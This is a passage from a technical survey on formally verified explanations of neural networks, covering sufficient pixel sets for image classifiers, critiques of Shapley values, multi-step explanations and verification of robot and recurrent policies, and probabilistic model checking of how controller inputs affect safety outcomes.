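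The largest network that Boumazouza and colleagues tested is a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, with five convolutional layers and connections that skip some of them. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. With ε at 2/255, one round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds, which shrink the region, freed 476 and took about 32 minutes. The full procedure adds the individual tests, which can only free more pixels, but the paper reports an average of only 241 free pixels for it and does not explain the drop. If the lower figure is right, about three quarters of the image has to stay fixed.

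### Starting with a smaller network

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation each check needs by shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave similarly over the region, such as a group whose outputs all stay close to 1, into one neuron with a bound on the error. The smaller network outputs ranges guaranteed to contain the original's scores, so a set of pixels that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

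If a check fails on the smaller network, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original also changes its answer, the pixel must stay fixed. If not, the merging caused the failure, and the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. Engineers have long used this method, called abstraction-refinement, to verify software and hardware.

The paper illustrates the idea with a simplified network that has three inputs and two classes. With only the third input fixed and three hidden neurons merged, the scores range from 4 to 28 for one class and from 17 to 59 for the other. These ranges overlap, so the check fails. With only two neurons merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. These do not overlap, which proves that the third input is sufficient.

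Given enough time, this procedure finds the same set as the plain deletion algorithm, and it was faster on all three datasets. On average it took 122 seconds instead of 208 for digits, 1,181 instead of 1,838 for CIFAR-10, and just under three hours instead of six and a half for traffic signs. When both were stopped after 100 seconds on a digit, its sets averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for plain deletion.

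### Large sets, many sets and unlikely images

Even the best of these methods often leaves hundreds of pixels fixed, too many for a person to take in easily. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that VeriX's sets are so large because they have to rule out every other class, including harmless confusions. For a stop sign, the mistake that matters is reading it as a 60 km/h limit. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks pixels by their effect on one chosen rival class and finds how many of the top-ranked pixels can change without the network choosing that class.

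The sizes of ViTaX's and VeriX's sets aren't directly comparable, because ViTaX returns pixels that may change and VeriX returns pixels that must not. In the same tests on traffic signs, ViTaX's sets averaged 31 pixels and VeriX's averaged 765. An analyst who cares about confusion with one particular class can also run the deletion algorithm against that class alone. This can only make it easier to free pixels, since the verifier has fewer classes to rule out.

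Wu and colleagues found that the set averaged 177 pixels when the dense digit network was right and 399 when it was wrong. Set size also separated digits from unfamiliar images better than the network's own confidence did. Training the network to resist small disturbances reduced the average for correct answers from 177 to 128 pixels and raised the share of correctly classified images for which no pixel needs to be fixed from 4% to 52%.

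A more basic difficulty is that one image usually has many minimal sets, none of which is the only reason for the answer. Trying to free the pixels in a different order can produce a different set, and finding the smallest one could mean searching through exponentially many. Some pixels belong to every minimal set, as altitude does in the runway case. An analyst can identify them by freeing each pixel alone and looking for a counterexample.

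Each free pixel varies independently of its neighbours, so the proof must cover images no camera would produce. This makes the proof harder but still valid, because an answer that holds for all the images also holds for the realistic ones. It also means that some pixels stay fixed only because of a counterexample that would never occur in practice. Reducing ε excludes the stranger images but weakens the guarantee. For one handwritten 0 in the VeriX experiments, every pixel could be free at an ε of 1%, so the set of fixed pixels was empty and gave no information about what the network relied on. Wu and colleagues suggest computing the sets for a range of ε values and showing them together as a map.

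### Cheaper methods and the dispute over Shapley values

Faster methods also return sets of pixels, but they don't prove that those pixels fix the answer. Anchors, a widely used tool, tests random variations of an image to find parts that nearly always preserve the answer. It took about a second or less per image, but when Bassan and colleagues checked its sets with a verifier, only 25% fixed the answer for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10.

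SHAP's scores estimate the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. An input's exact Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that input is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one by one. Three papers from 2023 compare these values with minimal sufficient sets. In these papers, an input is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

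*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant input has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. These results hold for exact Shapley values, so sampling error isn't the cause.

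This can happen with just two inputs if the output can be any number. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is 4 if x2 = 0 and 0 if x2 = 1. At x1 = x2 = 1, x1 alone fixes the output at 1, so x2 is irrelevant.

The expected output is 1.5 before either input is known. Revealing x1 first lowers it to 1, a change of −0.5. Revealing x2 first lowers it to 0.5, and revealing x1 afterwards raises it to 1, a change of +0.5. The two changes from revealing x1 average to 0, so x1 has a Shapley value of 0 even though it fixes the output. The irrelevant input, x2, has a Shapley value of −0.5, because revealing it changes the expected output by −1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second.

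*Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects the possible defence that a large value of the wrong sign marks an input that counted against the decision, because the irrelevant input in its tree plays no part in changing the decision either. The same is true of x2 here. Starting from (1, 1), changing x1 is enough to change the output, and changing x2 alone does not change it.

A better defence is that Shapley values divide the difference between this output and the average output among the inputs, and the average includes cases with x1 = 0, where x2 matters a great deal. An input that is irrelevant to one decision can still influence the output elsewhere in the region, as x2 does. On this view the values are correct, and the mistake is to read them as a ranking of what fixed the decision. This defence concedes the practical point of the three papers, since people who ask why a model refused a loan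 or misread a sign usually want to know what fixed that decision.

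## Robot navigation policies: which readings fixed a run of actions?

A robot's policy makes many decisions in a row, and each action affects what the robot observes next. Someone investigating a collision or a strange detour therefore wants to know which sensor readings, at which moments, fixed the whole run of actions. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) extended sufficient sets from single decisions to such runs.

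### Sufficient sets for several steps

They model the robot and its surroundings as a reactive system with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a condition I that initial states satisfy, and a transition relation T. The relation contains (s, a, s′) if taking action a in state s can lead to state s′. In each state s, the policy N outputs the action N(s). A run of k steps is a sequence of states s₁, …, sₖ in which s₁ satisfies I and every (sᵢ, N(sᵢ), sᵢ₊₁) belongs to T. The policy's actions in the run are a₁, …, aₖ, where aᵢ = N(sᵢ).

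A k-step sufficient set E = (E₁, …, Eₖ) contains some readings from each step, possibly none, such that:

for all x₁, …, xₖ: if (xᵢ, N(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) is in T for every i < k, and xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ for every i, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i

The free readings can take any value in their range, but only in combinations the transition relation allows. For example, a robot that turns on the spot stays at the same distance from its target, so fixing the distance at one step also fixes it at the next.

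The paper's toy case has a policy with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and two possible actions. The inputs are (1, 1, 1) at step 1 and (1, 0, 1) at step 2, and the policy chooses the same action both times. It chooses this action whenever the third input is 1, regardless of the other two. The transition relation requires only that the third input never change, so fixing that input at step 1 also fixes it at step 2, which determines both actions. The set ({3}, ∅), which fixes the third input at step 1 and no inputs at step 2, is therefore sufficient.

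By the same formula, (∅, {3}) is also sufficient, because if the third input is 1 at step 2 and never changes, it was 1 at step 1 too. This inference is valid, but a later reading cannot cause an earlier action. An analyst looking for causes should require that the readings up to each step fix that step's action, as the step-by-step methods below do.

### Four ways to search

The most direct method is unrolling, which joins k copies of the policy into one large network, with constraints between the copies that express the transition relation. The result is an ordinary feedforward network with k times as many inputs, so any search designed for single decisions also works on it, including the deletion algorithm used for images. But each query covers all k copies, and a verifier's running time can grow exponentially with network size.

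The method that takes the least computation finds a sufficient set for each step separately and combines them. The combined set is sufficient because each action follows from its own step's readings. But the method ignores what carries over from one step to the next, so it can keep readings that the run doesn't need. In the toy case it returns ({3}, {3}), which includes one more reading than necessary.

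Bassan and colleagues' forward method takes the transitions into account with only one copy of the policy per query:

1. Fix every reading at every step.
2. Run the deletion algorithm on the readings at step 1, checking only a₁.
3. Move to step 2 and leave the choices for step 1 as they are. Connect the two steps through the transition relation, with a₁ entered as a known action, and free every reading that a₂ does not need.
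4. Continue in the same way up to step k.

A lemma justifies using a single copy of the network. While the search is on step i, the readings already kept guarantee the actions before step i. All readings after step i are still fixed, so no later action can change unless aᵢ does. The verifier therefore only has to check aᵢ, whereas an unrolled query has to allow for a change in any of the k actions. In the toy case, the forward method keeps the third input at step 1 and then frees everything at step 2.

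This produces a minimal set, meaning that removing any reading would let the action at its step change. Finding a minimum set, one with the fewest readings possible, is much harder this way because the search has to try every sufficient set for step 1 with every possible continuation.

The fourth method looks for the opposite of sufficient sets. A contrastive set is a set of readings whose change can alter at least one action while all other readings stay fixed. Every sufficient set must include at least one member of every contrastive set, since otherwise all the members of some contrastive set would be free and an action could change. The reverse also holds: a set that includes a member of every contrastive set is sufficient. A set that shares at least one member with each set in a collection is called a hitting set, and a minimum hitting set is the smallest of these. A minimum hitting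 set of all the contrastive sets is therefore a minimum sufficient set. (Hitting sets return later for circuits inside vision networks.)

At step 1 of the toy case, the minimal contrastive sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. At step 2, changing the third input alone would alter the action, but that input can change only if it also changes at step 1, so the contrastive set for the run contains the third input at both steps. The third input at step 1 belongs to all three sets, so it forms a hitting set by itself, which again gives ({3}, ∅).

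To find the contrastive sets of a longer run, the method works backwards. It starts with a contrastive set for a single step i, which a verifier can often find quickly because small changes tend to alter a network's choice. It then checks whether the earlier steps permit the change:

- If the change is possible with all earlier readings as they were, the set is contrastive for the whole run.
- If it is possible only when some readings at step i − 1 change too, the method adds those readings and repeats the check one step further back.
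- If no change at earlier steps makes it possible, the method discards the set.

The search can stop as soon as it reaches a step where nothing needs to change, because a state with every reading fixed blocks all influence from earlier steps. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case, but the method also skips any candidate that contains a contrastive set it has already found.

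### GridWorld and TurtleBot

Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on policies trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good outcomes. In GridWorld, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 grid. Its eight inputs are its own two coordinates, the target's two coordinates, and an obstacle reading in each direction. TurtleBot is a real wheeled robot that can turn left, turn right or go forward. Its policy has nine inputs: seven laser distance readings, spaced 30° apart, and the angle and distance to the target.

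When TurtleBot turns by 30°, only one of its seven laser readings is new. The other six move one place along, the angle to the target shifts by a known amount, and the distance to the target stays the same. To keep the transitions this simple, Bassan and colleagues used only runs in which every action except perhaps the last is a turn, so the TurtleBot results do not cover a robot driving around a room.

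They recorded 100 runs on each task and also analysed every shorter run formed by the first few steps of each. This gave 931 GridWorld runs of up to 14 steps and 647 TurtleBot runs of up to 8. They used Marabou, a solver-based verifier, with a limit of three hours per step of the run. The table shows the GridWorld results, and its averages cover only the runs that each method solved in time.

| Goal | Method | Average time | Average size | Runs solved |
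|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal set | Unrolling | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| | Each step alone (not guaranteed minimal) | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| | Forward | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Minimum set | Unrolling | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| | Each step alone (not guaranteed minimum) | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% |
| | Forward | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| | Backward | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The GridWorld runs average between five and six steps, or 40 to 50 readings. Analyzing each step separately keeps most of these readings, but with the backward method, about seven are enough to fix the run's actions. In one eight-step run, four readings from the first step and one from the sixth fix the agent's entire path, whatever the other 59 are.

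Some of the figures for unrolling are hard to accept. Its largest minimal set has 112 readings, which is every reading in a run of 14 steps. But the target never moves, so once its coordinates are fixed at the first step, fixing them again later adds nothing, and a minimal set can't include them at every step. Similarly, if the minimum sets for the 29.8% of runs that unrolling solved really averaged 14 readings, those for the other runs would have to average about four to give the backward method's average of seven. Yet no method returned a set with fewer than five. Bassan and colleagues don't discuss either discrepancy. A search that keeps a reading whenever a query runs out of time would explain the first. The forward method is clearly faster than unrolling on GridWorld, but the comparison of 33 readings with 18 is weak evidence of how small a set unrolling could find.

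The speed advantage over unrolling also depends on the task. On TurtleBot, the forward method took 764 seconds on average to find a minimal set and unrolling took 1,084, and both returned sets of six readings. The backward method found minimum sets for 96.8% of the TurtleBot runs, in 267 seconds on average, while unrolling found them for 27.1%.

These policies are tiny, with two hidden layers of 8 units each for GridWorld and 32 each for TurtleBot. Finding a minimum set is impractical for much larger networks, even for a single decision. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) puts the practical limit for classifiers at 20 to 60 ReLUs. Sharing work between queries might reduce the computation, since the queries differ mainly in the inputs they fix. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) does this in the search for a minimal set by letting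 a verifier reuse in one query what it learned from another.

### What LIME and SHAP pick instead

Bassan and colleagues also tested whether the readings that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were sufficient, taking as many readings as the backward method's set contained. For single-step runs, LIME's readings were sufficient in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP's in 2% and 23%. For longer runs, neither method's readings were sufficient in more than 2.1% of cases on either task.

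The test is strict because there may be only one sufficient set of the minimum size, and a method that ranked all of that set's readings near the top would still fail if it put one other reading above them. The results show that the top few readings in such a ranking are a poor guide to what fixed a run, but a longer list from the same ranking might do better.

*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a tool that removes inputs and connections from a policy, then uses model checking, an exhaustive analysis of the states a system can reach, to test whether the policy still performs well. If it does, the policy doesn't need the removed inputs, but they may still have influenced the original policy's actions.

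### Policies with memory

The GridWorld and TurtleBot policies choose each action from the current readings alone. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new readings:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The action at step t depends on the hidden state hₜ, so a reading can influence an action many steps later, even if nothing in the surroundings preserves its effect. The analysis treats the hidden state as one more variable passed from step to step, and Bassan and colleagues say their approach extends to recurrent networks.

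With a recurrent policy, however, the forward method would lose part of its advantage. Each query needs only one copy of the policy, but it must include every transition up to that step, and each transition includes the network's update of its memory. A query about step 50 would contain about 50 copies of g.

An invariant avoids the copies. It is a statement about the memory that holds at the start and continues to hold after every step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, illustrate it with a network that has a single memory value:

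vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with v₀ = 0 and every xₜ between −3 and 3

Suppose the question is whether the output vₜ can reach 16 within five steps. Unrolling would need five copies of the network. An alternative is to use the invariant that the memory before step t is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at step 1, where the memory is 0. If it holds before step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the limit for the memory before step t + 1. The output is therefore at most 15 after five steps. Both parts of the proof need only one copy of the network, with the memory as an input that can take any value the invariant allows.

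Jacoby and colleagues' tool searches for such limits automatically. It proposes a limit that grows in proportion to time, then loosens it if the verifier cannot prove it, or tightens it if it holds but is too weak to prove the property. On a small speaker-recognition network and a sequence of 180 steps, the tool finished in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling ran for 24 hours without finishing. On six networks of about 220 units each, it proved 67% of 2,850 queries about small disturbances of the input, and the rest were inconclusive. Longer sequences were harder because the limits keep growing with time, while the real memory values usually do not.

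An analyst can also use an invariant to check whether earlier observations influenced an action. If the policy chooses the same action for every memory value that the invariant allows, nothing the robot observed earlier influenced that action. If the action varies, the check is inconclusive, because the invariant may allow memory values that never occur.

### How large a recurrent network can be

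Recent tools can check more kinds of properties, but still only on small networks. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify one or several agents with memory, including properties with no time limit, such as an agent never leaving a safe area. They prove that properties over a fixed number of steps are always decidable for networks built from linear pieces, but that no algorithm can decide every property that has no time limit. For those, they use invariants or search for runs that return to an earlier state and so can repeat forever. For properties with a time limit, their method was up to ten times faster than earlier work.

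Linear bounds also work on recurrent networks, but any looseness at one step carries into the next through the hidden state and builds up. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce this error by splitting a few hidden units of undecided sign into a positive and a negative case. They split units at early steps first because this tightens the bounds at all later steps. They tested image classifiers that read a picture as a sequence, and increased the disturbance until the ordinary bounds failed. With 64 hidden ReLUs, splitting recovered the proof for 32 of 50 pictures when the sequence had 8 steps, but for only 12 of 50 when it had 32 steps. For LSTMs, a widely used recurrent design with more complicated units, the largest test had 32 hidden units and 7 steps, and splitting recovered 8 of 50 proofs. All these proofs concern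 small disturbances, whereas a search for sufficient sets lets readings vary over their whole range, which makes the bounds looser still.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) computes sufficient sets for outputs at particular time steps in networks whose units send pulses over time. Its first version used a logic solver and took hours.

### Which memories can occur

A more basic difficulty is that most combinations of hidden values never arise. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) study the share of a robot's possible memories that would make it choose an action leading to a collision, given its position and readings. If only some memories do, the memory alone decides whether the collision happens. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at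 least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

They therefore estimate it by sampling. During training they record which hidden states occur in which positions, and train a classifier to recognise hidden states that can occur. They then draw hidden states at random, discard those the classifier rejects, and run the policy on the rest. For comparison, they run a bound-based method with the same classifier, and repeat the sampling without the classifier. The table shows the results for navigation on grids of three sizes, using up to a million samples.

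| Grid | Hidden units | Bound-based method | Filtered sampling | Unfiltered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43%, 216 s | 1.42%, 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01%, 1,051 s | 13.37%, 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | no result in 45 min | 0.79%, 0.02 s | 4.94% |

Unfiltered sampling greatly overstates the danger on the smallest grid, because most of the failures it finds come from memory states the robot could never reach. In another task, where two agents push a box together, the sampling method handled networks with 32 hidden units.

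Each estimate has an error margin at 99% confidence. For the largest grid, the margin is 2.61 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.79% is compatible with no collisions. The margins assume that the classifier is as accurate on randomly drawn hidden states as on its test examples, and that training visited nearly all the hidden states that can occur. The estimates weight all the states that can occur equally, regardless of how often the robot is in them.

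Another option is to replace the network with a simpler controller and verify that. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent policy and then build a finite-state controller that imitates it. The controller's memory has a fixed set of possible states, so a model checker can calculate exactly how well it performs in a known environment. An analyst could also read off which observations change its memory and which actions depend on that memory. The results apply only to the controller, so they are useful if the robot runs it instead of the network.

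*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists recurrent policies among the field's main open problems. Most tools still check one decision at a time, and there are no standard benchmarks for properties that span several steps. No method yet describes which memories can occur without either listing them all or including too many impossible ones. Transformer policies raise the problem in another form, because they attend to a history of varying length instead of keeping a hidden state of fixed size.

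## Feedback controllers: what changes when one state variable changes?

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system and acts on it. Most of its inputs are meant to influence the action, so engineers rarely want to prove that one has no influence. They want to know whether changing one variable moves the action in the right direction and by a sensible amount, and whether the change affects the system's later behavior. A verifier can answer the first question from the network alone, but the second also requires a model of the controlled system.

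### Right direction, sensible size

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, present diffRL, a framework for checking learned controllers in computer networks. Earlier tools in that field checked one fixed state at a time, such as a video player with an almost empty buffer and a given slow connection. diffRL covers whole ranges of states. The user gives a range for every input, a limit ε on how far inputs may change, and a tolerance d for the action. For a policy π and an input region R, the two main properties are:

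robustness: for all x in R and all s with every |sᵢ| ≤ ε: |π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d

monotonicity in input i: for all x in R and all s with 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε and every other entry 0: π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d

The second formula applies when the action should rise with the input, and its two terms swap places when the action should fall. A controller that always takes the same action satisfies both properties, so they are useful only as safety checks on a controller that already performs well.

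The tolerance avoids the boundary problem described earlier, because a flip between neighbouring actions doesn't count as a violation. But it weakens a proof of monotonicity. With d = 0, if no increase of 0.01 ever lowers the action, no larger increase does either, because a larger increase is a series of small ones. With a tolerance of two levels, a video player could still pass if it lowered its quality by two levels at one small step and two more at the next, while the connection kept getting faster.

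### Two copies and a list of forbidden pairs

Both properties compare two runs, so diffRL uses the two-copy encoding and sets the second copy's inputs to the first copy's plus s. Most of these policies choose the action with the highest score, but verifiers work best when the highest-scoring action is specified in advance. diffRL therefore lists every pair of actions that would violate the property. For each pair, it uses a verifier to check whether some allowed x and s make the first copy choose one action and the second copy the other. The property fails exactly when such x and s exist for at least one pair.

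For a player with six quality levels, where a drop of three or more levels is a violation, the forbidden pairs are 4→1, 5→2, 6→3, 5→1, 6→2 and 6→1. A controller with 30 actions needed 105 pairs for monotonicity and 210 for robustness, because robustness forbids large changes in both directions. A later section on networks that encode logic formulas explains why exact tests of monotonicity are hard in general, but these controllers have small networks and few actions.

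Zangooei and colleagues limited each query to ten minutes and used up to three verifiers: Marabou, α,β-CROWN, and Gurobi, a general solver for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They set ε to 0.01 for the main results.

### Video streaming, radio capacity and congestion

Pensieve chooses the quality of the next few seconds of video from recent download speeds, the amount of video in the buffer, and similar measurements. A higher measured speed should not lower the quality. When each input could vary over the middle 60–80% of its range, the verifiers settled most queries, some with proofs and others with violations. Over the full ranges, many queries timed out.

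The researchers also checked versions of Pensieve saved during training. Early versions of the larger network, with 103,174 parameters, violated the property more often than later ones, but a few violations remained at the end. Some pairs that a verifier had proved impossible became possible after more training, so an engineer who continues training a controller has to repeat the proofs. A smaller network with 27,142 parameters earned almost the same reward and left about 45% fewer queries unresolved, which is a good reason to prefer it.

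CMARS divides radio capacity among "slices", which are groups of mobile users with similar needs. It should not give a slice more capacity when other slices become busier, or less when that slice's signal gets worse. Its networks have two or three layers of 32 units and choose among 15 or 30 amounts of capacity. A change in the wrong direction counted as a violation only if it was at least 8 steps for networks with 15 amounts, or 16 steps for those with 30. The networks with 30 amounts mostly complied. Among those with 15, the three-layer network had many more violations than the two-layer one.

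In one counterexample for CMARS, the network has few devices, little traffic and no recent breaches of service guarantees, and the policy gives the slice 3 blocks of capacity. When the inputs change by at most 0.1% of their ranges, the policy gives it 29. A measurement error too small to notice could therefore make the policy give almost all the capacity to a slice that needs hardly any.

The robustness check varies all inputs at once, so the counterexample does not show which variable changed the action. An engineer can find one that does by switching the 19 inputs to their values in the counterexample, one at a time, until the action changes.

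Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data. Its network outputs the average of a random adjustment to the sending rate, so diffRL compares the averages of the two copies and looks for a clear switch from speeding up to slowing down, or the reverse for robustness. With each of the nine inputs limited to 70% of its range, all three verifiers proved all three tested properties. Over the full ranges, Gurobi found violations of all three, and the other two verifiers timed out. The proofs cover only about 4% of the volume of the full region, because 0.7⁹ is about 0.04. They apply to a retrained version of Aurora, since many verifiers do not support the original's activation function.

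Some violations may involve situations that never occur. Pensieve and Aurora receive several past measurements as separate inputs, and diffRL by default lets these vary independently, although real measurements depend on one another. If a counterexample is unrealistic, the engineer can add constraints that exclude measurement histories like it and rerun the check.

No verifier was best on every network. Gurobi settled every query for the two-layer CMARS networks but timed out on some queries for the three-layer networks. On the three-layer network with 15 amounts, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. α,β-CROWN finished every query for the three-layer network with 30 amounts, but it usually found fewer violations than Marabou. Marabou could not process the larger Pensieve network. For about 60% of the queries settled on that network, only one of the other two verifiers reached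 an answer.

### From single actions to outcomes

diffRL checks one decision at a time, and the explanations of robot runs in the previous section also stop at the actions. Neither shows whether a changed action leads to a different result. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips. Before each trip it sees a traffic light, which is red or green with equal probability, and a battery warning, which appears on 1% of trips. If the warning is on, the robot recharges. Otherwise it takes the left route on red and the right route on green, and both routes are equally long and safe. If it drives despite a warning, its battery dies with probability 0.5.

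| What the robot sees | Trips with a changed action | Chance that the battery dies within 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0% | 0% |
| Light always green | 49.5% | 0% |
| Warning always off | 1% | 39% |

The light influences far more actions than the warning does, but only the warning influences whether the robot breaks down.

To compute such probabilities, an analyst combines the policy with a model of its environment. In each state the policy picks an action, and the model then gives the probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to each possible next state s′. The result is a Markov chain, a system in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0 and

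pₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum covers all possible next states. For a robot that ignores warnings and is about to start a trip, this becomes pₖ = 0.005 + 0.995 · pₖ₋₁, so p₁₀₀ = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The calculation covers every possible sequence of events, so the result has no sampling error.

### Cutting an input and recomputing

Dennis Gross and Helge Spieker used this calculation in 2024 to measure what an input contributes to safety. Their tool, VERINTER, appeared in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. It works as follows:

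1. Start in the initial state and run the policy to get its action.
2. Use the environment model to find every state that can follow, with its probability.
3. Repeat for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Pass the resulting chain to Storm, a model checker, which computes the probability of a chosen event.
5. Cut an input by setting all weights on its connections to 0, then repeat steps 1 to 4.

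The tool has to rebuild the chain after the cut because the altered policy may reach different states. The table shows four of the five environments that Gross and Spieker tested.

| Environment | Event | Input cut | Probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Two jobs completed | Passenger's x-coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | Road crossed | px₀ | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Avoidance | No collision | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
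| Stock market | No bankruptcy | Selling price | 1 | 1 |

In the fifth, Crazy Climber, the paper gives the probability of avoiding a fall as 0 both before and after the cut, although its text says the policy avoids falls. The 0 may be the probability of falling.

Without the passenger's x-coordinate, the taxi may take a different route and still complete both jobs.

Testing each input this way requires a new chain, so a quick ranking of the candidates is useful. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) ranks a network's units by correlation. The method runs the policy on all states relevant to a property and builds a graph that links units whose activity rises and falls together. A unit ranks highly if it has strong links to other highly ranked units. Correlation alone does not show influence, so the paper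 checks the top inputs by cutting them.

For a taxi that should complete two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs over 206 states were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Cutting them reduced the probability of success from 1 to 0.25, apparently because the taxi was guessing among four possible destinations. For a single job, with only 12 states, the top inputs were the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of jobs completed, and cutting them reduced the probability of success to 0. Gross and Spieker report the effect of cutting these inputs together, so the results do not show that each one matters.

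### Influence on actions and influence on outcomes

Attribution scores for a controller's actions may not show how its inputs affect outcomes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) concludes that Shapley values computed for a policy explain how inputs contribute to its decisions, but not how they contribute to its performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives an example in which an input makes an agent turn right at a junction. The input gets credit for the turn but not for the result, because the left path to the goal is just as long.

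A larger example comes from a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, calculated a 2.9% probability that the blood bank would run out within 200 steps. The policy ordered 14 units in 11.8% of the reachable states. When Gross changed all these orders to 6 units, the probability fell only slightly, to 2.87%. The 11.8% counts every reachable state once, however rarely the bank is in it, so the share of actual orders affected may be much smaller.

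Removing inputs had much larger effects. Removing the input for the amount of the freshest stock raised the probability of running out by 1,048%, to about 33%. Removing the one for the oldest stock lowered it slightly. Removing the amount on order made no difference, and Gross suggests that the policy had learned not to use it. A simpler explanation is that the previous order has already arrived by the time the policy places a new one, so this input adds no information.

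These studies give less evidence for the opposite case, an input that changes few actions but matters greatly, because they do not report how many actions change when an input is cut. The closest comparison is in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), which analysed a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy had 47 inputs, and the model had 717 states. Gross shuffled one input's values among the states and recorded how often the policy's choice changed. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours ranked first in 93.4% of states. Cutting that input also reduced survival the most, so the two measures agree here. The policy may be continuing earlier doses instead of responding to the patient's condition.

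The sepsis model also limits how much any input can affect survival. The trained policy matches the best possible survival probability, 87.5%, and the worst possible is 63.3%. Even a change that made every decision as bad as possible could therefore lower the survival probability by no more than about 24 percentage points.

### A verifier or an environment model

diffRL needs the trained network, a range for each input, and a verifier that supports the network's architecture. It needs no model of the environment, but its queries become harder as the network grows. VERINTER only runs the network, once in each state, so the network's size matters much less. It needs an environment model with known probabilities, a finite set of states and actions, and a policy without memory, and its answers are only as accurate as that model.

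The number of states is the main limit on this method. The platelet model has 1,684,220 states, but the model checker analyses only the 5,209 that the trained policy can reach and that are relevant to running out. If the full model is small enough to analyse, the model checker can also compute the best possible policy. For platelets, that policy reduces the probability of running out to about 3 in 10 billion, so the trained network is a poor choice there. The method is more useful when the full model is too large to analyse but the part the policy reaches is small enough.

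### Influence, or damage from an unfamiliar value?

Setting an input's weights to 0 has the same effect as fixing that input at 0. If this changes no action in any reachable state, the input has no influence in those states, because states that differ only in that input become identical once it is 0. If an action does change, the result is harder to interpret, because the input may never be 0 in that situation.

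For example, the taxi's first passenger always has the same destination, so the destination gives the policy no information during that job. Yet the destination's x-coordinate was one of the three inputs whose removal reduced the probability of success to 0. If removing it contributed to that failure, it did so by giving the policy a false value, not by depriving it of information.

The platelet result may have a similar cause. The bank runs out more than eleven times as often when the policy's input for fresh stock is fixed at 0 units, although this should make the policy order more and the bank run out less often. The storage limit of 30 units may be the reason, because it makes orders that are too large unavailable. A companion study of bridge maintenance, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), states that the software replaces an unavailable action with the first available one. If it does the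 same for platelets, an order that is too large becomes no order, and the 1,048% increase would partly reflect how the software handles impossible orders.

The bridge study uses a fairer test, which replaces an input with another value that can occur. Its policy maintains three bridges over 20 years, with a 3.55% probability that one of them fails. When the year input was always set to one of the last four years, this probability rose to 7.5%. The policy had learned to neglect maintenance near the end, because failures after the 20 years don't affect its reward. A false year can still be inconsistent with the other inputs, such as year 16 with three nearly new bridges, but the year itself did occur in training.

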